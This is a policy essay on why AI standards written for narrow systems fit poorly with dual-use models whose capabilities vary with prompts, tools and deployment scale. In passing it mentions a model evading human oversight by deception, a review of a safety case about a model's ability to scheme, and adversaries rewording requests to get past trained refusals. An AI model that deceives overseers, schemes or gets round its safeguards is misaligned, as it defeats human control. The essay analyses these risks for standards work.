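# Gaps in technical standards for dual-use AI models whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and scale of deployment

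## What technical standards do, and what counts as a dual-use model

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements or guidance for a product or process. A standards body usually adopts it by consensus, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract relies on it. International work on AI standards took shape in the late 2010s, when most commercial AI was narrow, with each system doing one task or a few, such as credit scoring or image classification. The leading models are now general-purpose, and some are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial purposes and seriously harmful ones, such as cyberattacks or weapons development. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most AI-specific risk standards date from the period of narrow AI, while the capabilities of newer systems depend on context, prompting and the tools connected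 to them.

The same model weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can be used in different ways. A member of the public might type a question into a chat window and read the answer. Someone who knows the subject well might write a long prompt with background, worked examples and an instruction to check each step. A programmer might connect the model to a command line, so that it can run programs and read the results, and let it use several million tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes) on a single job. A company might run thousands of copies at once. The weights are identical in all four cases, so if an auditor certifies "the model", it is unclear which of these uses the certificate covers.

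Part of the difficulty is that people often use "AI model" and "AI system" interchangeably. US Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines them separately. An AI model is the component of an information system that produces outputs from inputs. An AI system is any software, hardware, tool or application that operates wholly or partly using AI. By these definitions, the example contains one model and at least four systems. The other part of the difficulty is that a certificate means something different under each kind of standard.

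### What each kind of standard would certify

A management-system standard sets how an organisation must run its processes, not how well a product must perform. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an example for AI. To certify a company against it, an auditor examines policies, responsibilities, records and reviews. The certificate would be valid whichever of the four uses the company sells, and a buyer would learn little from it about any of them except that the company has a procedure for considering them.

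Product-safety standards start from the product and the people it could hurt. ISO 14971, for medical devices, is one example, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets out the general approach for people who draft such standards. The maker declares an intended use, identifies reasonably foreseeable misuse and reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Ziosi and colleagues point out that "risk" has a different meaning here than in ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management in organisations. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad, while Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A product-safety certificate for an AI model would cover only the uses that the maker declared or should have expected. Those would surely include use through a chat window, but might not include use through a command line.

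Testing standards specify how to measure something, and a result holds for the configuration tested. Few such standards exist for advanced models. In a comment to the US standards agency NIST after the 2023 order, the evaluation company Apollo Research noted that auditing and conformity assessment had settled definitions from older general standards, but that evaluation, red-teaming and benchmarking had few that were authoritative or widely recognised, and it offered its own. Red-teaming searches for a capability and can show that it exists, but does not estimate how often it would appear in ordinary use. Benchmarking estimates how likely a behaviour is over a certain range of inputs. In the example, a good benchmark score from short chat questions covers only that kind of input, and a tester would need a separate argument to apply it to a model with a command line.

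Reporting standards govern what a developer must disclose and to whom. A developer could describe all four uses honestly in a report without anyone being obliged to make them safe. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers are uneven in publishing documentation of intended uses and limits, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

### Who writes them, and how a voluntary text gains force

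The main international committee is SC 42, which belongs to a joint technical committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO says the committee was created in 2017 and that its secretariat is ANSI, the American national standards body. According to an archived page from December 2020, ISO counted 6 published standards, 22 in development and 31 participating members. A later catalogue, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists 45 published standards.

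The members are national bodies, not companies, although companies employ many of the experts who write the drafts. Each country usually has a committee that mirrors the international one. Britain's committee, described in BSI's *ART/1*, mirrors both SC 42 and the European committee JTC 21, and has 110 items in progress. Experts write successive drafts, national bodies comment and vote, and the editors work through the objections. Consensus requires that no important interest maintains its opposition on a point of substance, but it does not require unanimity. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so the drafters of ISO/IEC 42001 had begun before ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022. ISO/IEC JTC 1 runs workshops with AI developers and reports that several new projects grew out of them, but each new project must still go through the same stages.

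JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, and much of its work supports EU law. At NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, staff write a draft, publish it for comment and revise it, without a vote of countries. On 24 November 2026, NIST announced a draft on measuring how much a model helps people with a task, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are scheduled to close on 22 February 2027. NIST's process is quicker than ISO's, but it leaves the work more exposed to a change of government.

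NIST's centre for advanced models has been renamed twice, but its tasks have changed much less. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Since the autumn of 2026 it has been called CAISSI, the abbreviation given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The 2026 task list repeats the 2025 one almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable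 risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its place in government is less settled. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

All of these texts are voluntary when first published. They can gain force through law, procurement and audits, and law is the strongest of these. In the EU, once the Commission has listed a European standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets those requirements. In procurement, a ministry or bank can write a standard into its tender, and suppliers who want the contract then comply. Audits produce certificates that customers can ask for and insurers can make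 a condition of cover.

The United States leans towards the softer routes. At the launch of an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Some in the industry also want standards. Apollo Research argued that clear standards put small businesses on a level footing and spare everyone costly changes when regulation arrives later. Whichever route is used, a standard gives assurance only about what its text covers, so a buyer whose tender requires a certificate for the chat window gets no assurance about how the model behaves outside it.

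### The 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110 contains the best-known official definition. A "dual-use foundation model" had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, not on a collection for one task.
- It generally uses self-supervision, a way of training in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data itself, such as the next word, without human labels.
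- It contains "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers that make up the weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order introduced its three examples of such tasks with "such as", so the list was not exhaustive. The first was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across many targets. The third was evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

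Four of the five conditions concern how the model is made and how broadly it applies, and a reader of its technical documents could check most of them. The fifth, performance, requires a test, but the definition does not specify the test's prompts, tools or budget, or how much effort counts as "easily" modifying a model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, plainly modifies a model. Connecting a command line changes the system around the model but not its weights. If the dangerous performance appears only with a command line connected, it is not obvious that the clause applies on a strict reading, even though connecting one may take an afternoon. The order's concern with non-experts adds another variable, because judging whether a model lowers a barrier means comparing what a person achieves with and without it.

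The definition covers models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards", so it depends on what a model could do without those safeguards, not on how the released product normally behaves. Product safety assessments, by contrast, usually treat the guard on a saw as part of the saw and count it as reducing risk. The definition disregards safeguards because they can fail. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a second public draft of voluntary guidelines that the U.S. AI Safety Institute published in January 2025, described them as often brittle, since models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply when an adversary rewords the request or adds text to it.

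### The terms in use now

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The definition lost its legal basis that day, but people in the field still use it, and the misuse guidelines quote all of it except the closing sentence on safeguards.

Other terms have largely replaced the one defined in 2023. The EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" for the most capable general models and others with comparable impact. Developers and researchers commonly use "frontier model" for the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time, so its coverage changes over time. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, provides for a voluntary government review of any "covered frontier model" before wider release but does not define the phrase. According to the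 Congressional Research Service, the order left the definition to agencies, which were to decide through a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. The category is therefore narrower in subject than the 2023 definition, and outsiders cannot inspect the criteria.

*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Executive Order 14434 directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications from 29 September 2026, while existing statutes and regulations keep their wording. The order's use of the term includes the existing statutory definition of AI, so it covers systems such as spam filters. Elsewhere, the word typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal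 agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI". Wiley Rein's lawyers see a practical risk that federal terms will diverge from those in international standards, state laws and company compliance programmes. In a NIST title, "SI" can be read as "AI".

### Three claims about the gap

The complaint that older standards do not fit dual-use models bundles together three claims, and any one of them could hold without the others. Older standards, on this view, do not handle the way capability depends on:

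- (a) user inputs, as when the expert's long prompt gets more out of the model than the casual question;
- (b) the scale and setting of deployment, meaning how many people or copies use the model, with what access and what computing budget;
- (c) enhancement after training, such as tools, fine-tuning, or a scaffold, which is software that lets a model plan and work in repeated steps.

These categories can overlap. In the command-line case, the tool belongs under enhancement and the token budget under deployment. The claims are still worth keeping apart because a different party often makes the change. A user writes the prompt, a deployer decides how many copies to run, and the enhancement may come from a company that had no part in the training. A certificate in the developer's name does not bind these other parties. The U.S. AI Safety Institute addressed its guidelines mainly to the original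 developer, who has the most insight into the model, but acknowledged that design decisions further down the chain can alter the risk.

Each claim also requires evidence that capability varies in the way described and that the standards fail to address this variation. The second point is more open to dispute. A standard with no provision on prompts may still contain a general duty to consider foreseeable misuse, and those who think the gap is small can argue that clever prompts are among the most foreseeable forms of misuse. The counter-argument is that a duty with no specified method lets a tester stop after trying three prompts.

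The right response to a gap in standards depends on its cause. Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems by whether they come from a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk frameworks, or poor implementation of what has already been agreed. A drafting committee cannot supply a reliable way to measure a capability if nobody has found one yet. If a method exists and companies do not use it, a new standard may add little to the old one. Some of the danger also lies outside the model, because serious harm often requires physical infrastructure and means of distribution. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that existing measures, such as controls on dangerous materials, may do substantially more to determine the real-world risk.

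## Why a model's capability depends on who uses it, with what tools and at what scale

Apollo Research, the evaluation company that asked for better definitions in its comment to NIST, had already developed terms for describing how capability varies with circumstances. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) defines a system's affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to it. These include internet access, a code interpreter, a robot arm, a scaffold and the number of people who use the system. Guardrails, such as input filters, remove affordances.

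### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do after obtaining further affordances from its present position.

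Suppose a model could break into a certain badly maintained server if it had a command line and a standard piece of attack software. Breaking in is then an absolute capability of the model in every setting, but the other two answers change with the setting.

| Setting | Contextual: can it break in now? | Reachable: could it get there from here? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored on a disk, not running | No | No |
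| Chat window, user who only reads the answers | No | No |
| Command line and internet, attack software not installed | No | Yes, by downloading the software |
| Command line with the attack software installed | Yes | Yes |

The user matters most in the chat window. Someone who copies each command into their own terminal and pastes back the result makes up for the chat window's inability to run commands, which changes the "No" in the last column to "Yes". Two people with the same subscription can therefore have access to different capabilities. Whether the model would agree to help is a separate matter, which Sharkey and colleagues call propensity.

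Sharkey and colleagues treat prompts differently from tools. They count the system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts before the user's input) and any database the system consults as part of the system. Adding the manual for the attack software to the system prompt could therefore change even the system's absolute capabilities, although the weights stay the same. A scaffold program is an affordance, but the prompts inside it are part of the system. The distinction matters less to an auditor than it seems, because Sharkey and colleagues recommend a fresh audit when either the system or its affordances change.

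Tests can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities, but they cannot conclusively show that it is not, because there is always another prompt or tool to try. Behavioural testing therefore could not satisfy a standard that required proof that a capability is absent. Sharkey and colleagues hoped that studying the internal workings of models might one day provide such proof, but in 2023 they described that field as being in its infancy.

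The causal chain in the paper's title runs from decisions about training to effects in the world. Institutions and rules shape how a developer trains, secures and deploys a system. Training decisions determine the computing power and data used, and learning turns these into an internal structure, which determines the system's absolute capabilities and propensities. Affordances determine which capabilities the system can exercise, and the resulting behaviour affects the world. In the server example, an evaluation of the bare model examines the middle of the chain. Someone connects the command line at a later point in the chain, perhaps months afterwards and in another company. A thief who copies the weights can ignore the developer's deployment decisions. One of the paper's main recommendations is to audit any proposal to expand a system's affordances. Apollo sells evaluations and would gain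 from such a rule, but the paper's distinctions can be judged separately from that recommendation.

In its comment to NIST, Apollo Research attributed the gap in standards for dual-use models to the way their capabilities depend on prompts, deployment and later enhancement. It warned that quality management, which deals with known risks, might not be thorough enough for unknown ones. It argued that evaluations should cover the system with every affordance "that could realistically be made available to it".

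The tools a model can realistically be used with depend on how its developer releases it. A developer that offers a model only through its own app controls most of the tools. If it sells programmers access to the model, it has to guess what they will build. If it publishes the weights, the realistic set of tools includes anything that anyone can attach.

Even specialists are vague about what they are evaluating. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Showing that the language model alone cannot scheme would be little evidence that the same model cannot scheme when it has memory and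 tools.

### The regulatory argument

In July 2023, slightly before Apollo's vocabulary appeared, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) argued that the most capable general models needed their own rules. Its 24 authors, who came from AI companies, universities and think tanks, based their case on three problems.

Anderljung and colleagues described an "unexpected capabilities problem". Some skills, such as modular arithmetic and unscrambling words, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Other researchers dispute that the jumps are real, but the problem exists either way, because users also kept finding new abilities in models that had not changed. Telling a model to reason step by step, for example, improved its answers. Anderljung and colleagues compared the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available, and listed five ways of unlocking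 capability after release: fine-tuning, step-by-step prompting, external tools, automated searches for better prompts, and programs that build the model into something larger. Only fine-tuning alters the weights, so a rule that applied only when a developer modified the weights would not cover the other four.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Adversaries get around trained refusals, and whether an output is harmful may depend on facts that nobody can know during development. For example, the same copywriting skill can be used to write an internal newsletter or propaganda.

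The proliferation problem arises because running an advanced model costs vastly less than training it. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Copies can also spread beyond the developer's control. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The conditions a developer attaches to its own service do not apply to people who have their own copy.

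Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would miss some of the worst risks, because the dangerous user may be a criminal with no connection to a regulated sector. They wanted safety standards to cover development, release and the period afterwards, with a new risk assessment whenever significant information about capabilities emerged. They were mostly anticipating future risks, and wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have such dangerous capabilities. They also wrote that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

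### The arithmetic of scale

Scale changes the risk even if the model's abilities stay the same. The expected number of harmful events is the number of uses multiplied by the rate per use. If one use in a million causes harm, a tester who runs 10,000 trials can expect 0.01 harmful events and has about a 99% chance of seeing none. A billion uses at the same rate would produce an expected 1,000 harmful events.

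A test can find no harmful events even when a model would cause many of them at scale. If a tester sees none in 10,000 independent trials, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 harmful events. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about three million trials without a harmful event, and those trials would have to resemble real use.

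Extrapolation can partly make up for testing with far fewer queries than a deployed model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probabilities observed rose predictably with the number of queries, so the paper could forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as it tested. At that ratio, 10,000 trials would support forecasts for up to 10 million uses, which is only 1% of a billion.

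A standard could also include scale directly as a criterion. *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments* (Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung, 2024) proposes the number of people who use a model, or whom its outputs affect, as one proxy for its impact, alongside training compute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) translates companies' cyber thresholds into additional expected harm per year under different release conditions. The paper uses its own illustrative estimates as inputs, so for now its method is more useful than its numbers.

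If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, that chance is about 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred. A tester who reports a single-attempt success rate of 2% has described the model correctly, but that rate understates the chance that an attacker with a hundred tries will succeed.

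The 87% depends on independence, which often fails:

- The 2% may be an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose the model always succeeds against 2 servers in 100 and never against the other 98. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen server then still leave the chance at 2%. Less extreme variation between targets also pulls the figure below 87%.
- An attacker, or a scaffold that keeps notes, may learn from each failure. Later attempts then have a better chance than earlier ones, which can push the figure above 87%.
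- A provider that watches for abuse may close the account after the fifth attempt. Someone running a downloaded copy has no such limit.

The formula also does not account for whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a server can easily tell whether an attempt has worked. A hundred candidate recipes for a toxin are much less useful to someone who would need a laboratory to find the one that works.

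The expected number of events, by contrast, does not depend on whether the events are independent, provided the rate is a true average, but their spread over time does. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes a conjecture that applications relying on the same few models may fail together. An expected 1,000 events could then occur in one week, which is harder to cope with than three a day. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harm that builds up through repeated use, for example as people's beliefs and reliance on a chatbot gradually change, without any single event clearly breaking a requirement. Neither formula captures such harm, because an assessor has no events to count.

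### Whether safety is a property of the model

If harm depends this much on circumstances, putting requirements on the model at all may seem odd. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew roughly that conclusion in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). In their best example, a phishing email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with the malicious part on the linked page, which the model never processes. A developer could not stop a model writing such messages without also stopping it writing legitimate emails. They argued similarly that much of the information needed for biological weapons was already online, that the hard steps were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the agent, and that a user's questions along the way would mostly concern ordinary biology.

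They concluded that defences should sit mainly outside the model, in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and did not dismiss model testing. Two years later, Jeffrey Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026) illustrated the argument more playfully with a hypothetical system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". That deployment cannot do much damage, however clever the model inside, because an engineer has limited its output.

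The hot-dog example shows that restricting affordances works, but most buyers of a general-purpose model would refuse such a restriction, because a coding agent with only two possible outputs is not worth buying. Deciding which tools to withhold also requires knowing what the model could do with them, which depends partly on the model itself. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) supports this with a survey of controls on training data, on the model's learning and on the deployed system, each of which fails in characteristic ways when a developer relies on it alone.

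Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Apollo less than the titles suggest. They want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers could do with the best models, and they call for better offensive pipelines to find out. That means testing the model with strong tools and skilled operators, much as Apollo proposes. Apollo would use the results to decide whether a deployment should go ahead, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use them to tell defenders what to prepare for. Both uses need the same measurement, so a testing standard could serve either.

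Others draw the opposite conclusion from context-dependence and want models tested in many more settings. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) objects that most evaluations examine isolated prompts and responses without considering who is using the system and why. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's output changes with how the model is accessed and whether it uses web search. A benchmark run through an access method that ordinary users rarely use may therefore misrepresent the product they actually use.

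Testing a model in every setting is difficult because there are so many. Ten tools that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and five computing budgets raise that to 5,120, without varying the prompt or the user. Testers can use fewer settings to measure capability, because extra affordances, such as tools and computing, add to what a system could do. A careful test with the most generous realistic set therefore also covers the more restricted ones. However, the tester has to make the model use the tools well, since a poorly designed scaffold can hide an ability. This approach also doesn't work for behaviour, because a model that refuses a request in the fully equipped test may comply in a plain chat window. Testers still need to check propensities and safeguards in the settings people use.

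### Counting only the added harm

Kapoor and colleagues are also among the critics who ask how much harm a model adds to what people could already do. They call this marginal risk, and wrote about it for open-weight models. An assessor names the threat, describes existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left parts of this analysis incomplete. They judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had good tools for it, and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

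This is useful in a standard because it stops testers from reporting an answer as dangerous when it also appears in a library book. The cyber judgement, however, was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models have become much better at cyber tasks since early 2024, so that finding does not settle the question for current models. Kapoor and colleagues also said that their framework was not a complete basis for release decisions and did not cover unforeseen risks.

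The larger weakness is the choice of baseline. A company can compare its model with web search alone or with the most dangerous model already on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) found developers inconsistent about which baseline they meant. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 without any of them exceeding the limit. Publishing a model's weights makes this worse, because nobody can recall them if the baseline turns out to have been too high.

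Comparing risk with competitors had become common by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found some form of it in at least six of thirteen published frontier safety frameworks. The companies have a reasonable case, because if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards elsewhere may protect hardly anyone. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to reduce safeguards only if it announced the reduction and stayed more protective than the rival.

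Williams and colleagues argue that, for misuse, a competitor's riskier model justifies relaxing safeguards only if attackers know about that model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from combining the two. The justification is more clearly flawed for accidents. If one company's model sometimes gives harmful health advice, a second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes a second group of users, and expected harm rises with the number of uses. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk sensible in general, and easier to measure than absolute risk, but doubt that a competitor's model is a sound baseline.

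A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would prevent the drift, but it may require expensive safeguards against something any attacker can already do with a free download. A standard could require both figures, with the date and contents of each baseline. Readers would then see how much of a small marginal risk came from a cautious release and how much from more dangerous tools already being on the market.

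### Conclusions for standards

If a model's capability depends on circumstances, a testing standard has to require each result to come with a description of the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and of where the tested system begins and ends. A negative result does not carry over to a deployment that gives the model more resources or opportunities to act, so the standard also needs a rule for when to retest. How large a change should trigger retesting depends on how much particular tools and budgets add to capability, which has to be measured. A claim that some harm is rare also needs an estimate of how many times the model will be used.

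Model tests can still be useful when capability depends on context, and this dependence does not require anyone to test every context. It also does not settle who should be responsible for a deployment that the developer never saw. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticizes rules on uses, because they can burden developers indirectly and deter adoption, and rules on models, because capability increasingly comes from scaffolds and the computing used to run them. Variation in capability does not by itself show that the danger is large, since a harmful skill that improves tenfold from almost nothing may still be negligible.

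The argument also does not prove that the older standards fail. Product-safety standards already address the settings in which a product is used, through the concepts of intended use and foreseeable misuse. Such a standard is harder to apply to dual-use models if it assumes that the maker can describe those settings in advance, or that the product will stay much the same after assessment.

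## What the standards written for narrower AI systems require and assume

The general standards most relevant to dual-use models are ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety, and NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. How well they suit a model whose capability varies depends partly on which modal verbs they use. In ISO texts, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility.

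### What an organisation has to do

Auditors certify companies against only one of the five, ISO/IEC 42001. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The text requires an organisation to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems and its own role, such as developer, provider or customer. The organisation must write down what its management system covers, set criteria for acceptable risk, assess its risks, choose controls, and have management approve any remaining risk. It must also assess how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and society. It must then repeat the assessments, monitor results, run internal audits and correct failures.

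One annex of the standard lists 38 controls, on matters such as testing, logging and suppliers. An organisation can leave out a control if it records why. A second annex gives advice on applying the controls, and organisations don't have to justify departing from it. Most of the standard's material on testing is in this second annex.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023) covers the risk process in more depth but contains only guidance. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause, adding advice on AI where this was considered necessary. It adds nothing to three of the eight general principles, but has more to add about change. It advises developers to keep track of further uses of their systems, while acknowledging that contracts and intellectual property can make this difficult. It also advises organisations to look for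 previously unidentified risks.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, helps with the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The example form in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) has separate entries for a system's capabilities, purpose, intended uses, unintended uses, deployment environment and foreseeable misuse. An assessor who completes the form must therefore consider uses the maker did not intend.

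According to Ziosi and colleagues, Guide 51's method of reducing risk to an acceptable level begins by defining the system's purpose, boundaries, operating environment and likely users. A note in ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation use Guide 51's definition of risk instead of the standard's broader one.

NIST's framework groups its recommended outcomes under four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) reproduce many of these outcomes in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Under Map, an organisation documents the system's intended purposes and the settings in which people will use it. Under Measure, it chooses metrics and records any risks it cannot or will not measure. Under Manage, it decides whether the system achieves its purposes and whether to proceed with it, and it keeps a way to switch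 the system off if its results do not fit the intended use.

### Where the texts assume a known use and setting

All five assume that someone can state what the system is for. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine its risks according to the application, the intended use and the wider context, and one of its controls is to make sure that people use the system as intended. This works well for credit scoring, because a bank that used the scores to choose between job applicants would clearly be outside the intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model can satisfy the clause by declaring the intended use to be "help with writing, analysis and programming", but this excludes very little. Help with programming covers both a security engineer who looks for flaws in her own company's server and a criminal who looks for them in someone else's.

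The advice on measuring performance also reflects narrower systems. The advice is to choose criteria according to the task, and the example tasks are classification (sorting items into categories), regression (predicting numbers), ranking, clustering (grouping items) and dimensionality reduction (simplifying data). The worked example is the F1 score, a single number that combines a classifier's false alarms and misses. Testers may add other tasks, but the advice gives no criteria for assessing a model that writes attack software.

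In ISO/IEC 42001, "tooling resources" are what developers use to build and run a system, such as algorithms, data-preparation tools and evaluation methods. The examples do not include software that the finished system operates by itself, such as a command line. The advice on computing resources covers whether the system can run on a limited device, and the hardware's location and environmental impact. It does not mention that a model may be able to do more when it can use more computing on a task. The lists are open, so an organisation could record a command line and a token budget under these headings, but nothing in the text would prompt it to.

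The standards mostly leave each organisation to set the boundaries of its AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 recommends that the organisation document every party involved in the system's life cycle and their responsibilities. This is practical for a hospital with one supplier, but a developer that sells access to its model to many thousands of programmers may not know what most of them have built. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on setting boundaries for modular systems, and no standard way to list their dependencies or to assign responsibility where one company's product connects to another's.

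ISO/IEC 42001 recommends tests that resemble real operation as closely as possible. This is sensible advice for testing a product's reliability, but a tester who follows it when looking for dangerous capabilities may imitate the typical user, who is much less skilled than the attacker the developer should worry about.

The older standards provide for repeated assessment, although critics sometimes suggest that they assume a single round of verification. ISO/IEC 42001 requires new risk assessments at planned intervals "or when significant changes are proposed or occur", but it does not define a significant change. The advice on monitoring gives two reasons why a system's performance may change: it continues to learn during use, or the data it receives come to differ from the data it was built for. In both cases the concern is that the system will stop meeting its design goals and need retraining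 or repair. The advice does not cover the opposite case, in which users discover that an unchanged model can do more than its developer knew.

The clause on repeating impact assessments is worded slightly differently. It applies when significant changes "are proposed to occur", so, read literally, it does not cover a change nobody proposed, such as a new prompting method that spreads online. This may be a drafting error, and the planned reviews would eventually catch the change. But the wording matters because the impact assessment is where the standard requires organisations to consider misuse.

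The table separates what would breach ISO/IEC 42001 from what the standard permits and what it leaves unsaid.

| Subject | Would breach it | Permitted | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Assessing only the intended use | Assessing attacks by skilled users | How many scenarios to consider, and how skilled the attacker is |
| Testing | Having no methods for getting valid results | Giving the model a command line and a large token budget | Which prompts, tools, budgets and numbers of attempts to use |
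| Reassessment | Never repeating the risk assessment | Repeating it after every new scaffold | Which changes are significant |
| Other companies | Failing to control relevant products from suppliers | Warning customers about risks | Whether anyone tests what customers build |

Nothing in the standard prevents a developer from testing a dual-use model thoroughly. The gap is mostly in the last column.

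### One model in the ISO risk process

Suppose a developer offers a model through a chat app and also sells programmers access so they can connect it to their own software. The developer wants to manage the risk that someone will use the model to break into other people's servers. The ISO process for managing this risk has five steps, and user inputs, scale and later enhancement cause problems at different steps.

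| Step | User inputs | Scale and setting | Enhancement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Works | Works | Fails for customers' additions |
| Identification | Works | Works | Works for additions that someone can foresee |
| Analysis | No settled method | Works only with usage figures and realistic budgets | No settled method |
| Evaluation | Works | Fails if the limit is per use | Works until the next enhancement |
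| Treatment | Works in part | Works while the developer runs the model | Fails once others hold the weights |

To define the scope, the developer lists its two products, their intended uses, the expected number of users and how much computing each user can buy. Unusual prompts and heavy use cause no difficulty yet, because the developer only has to describe what it offers, but customers' additions do. A customer might give the model a command line and long-term memory, train it further on records of past attacks, and sell the result as a security product. Including such products in the scope makes the developer responsible for software it cannot inspect, while leaving them out excludes the versions most likely to be able to break into a server. Ziosi and colleagues add that the standards' distinction between producers, providers and users blurs when companies build on one another's models,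 because a customer that fine-tunes a model is both a user and a producer.

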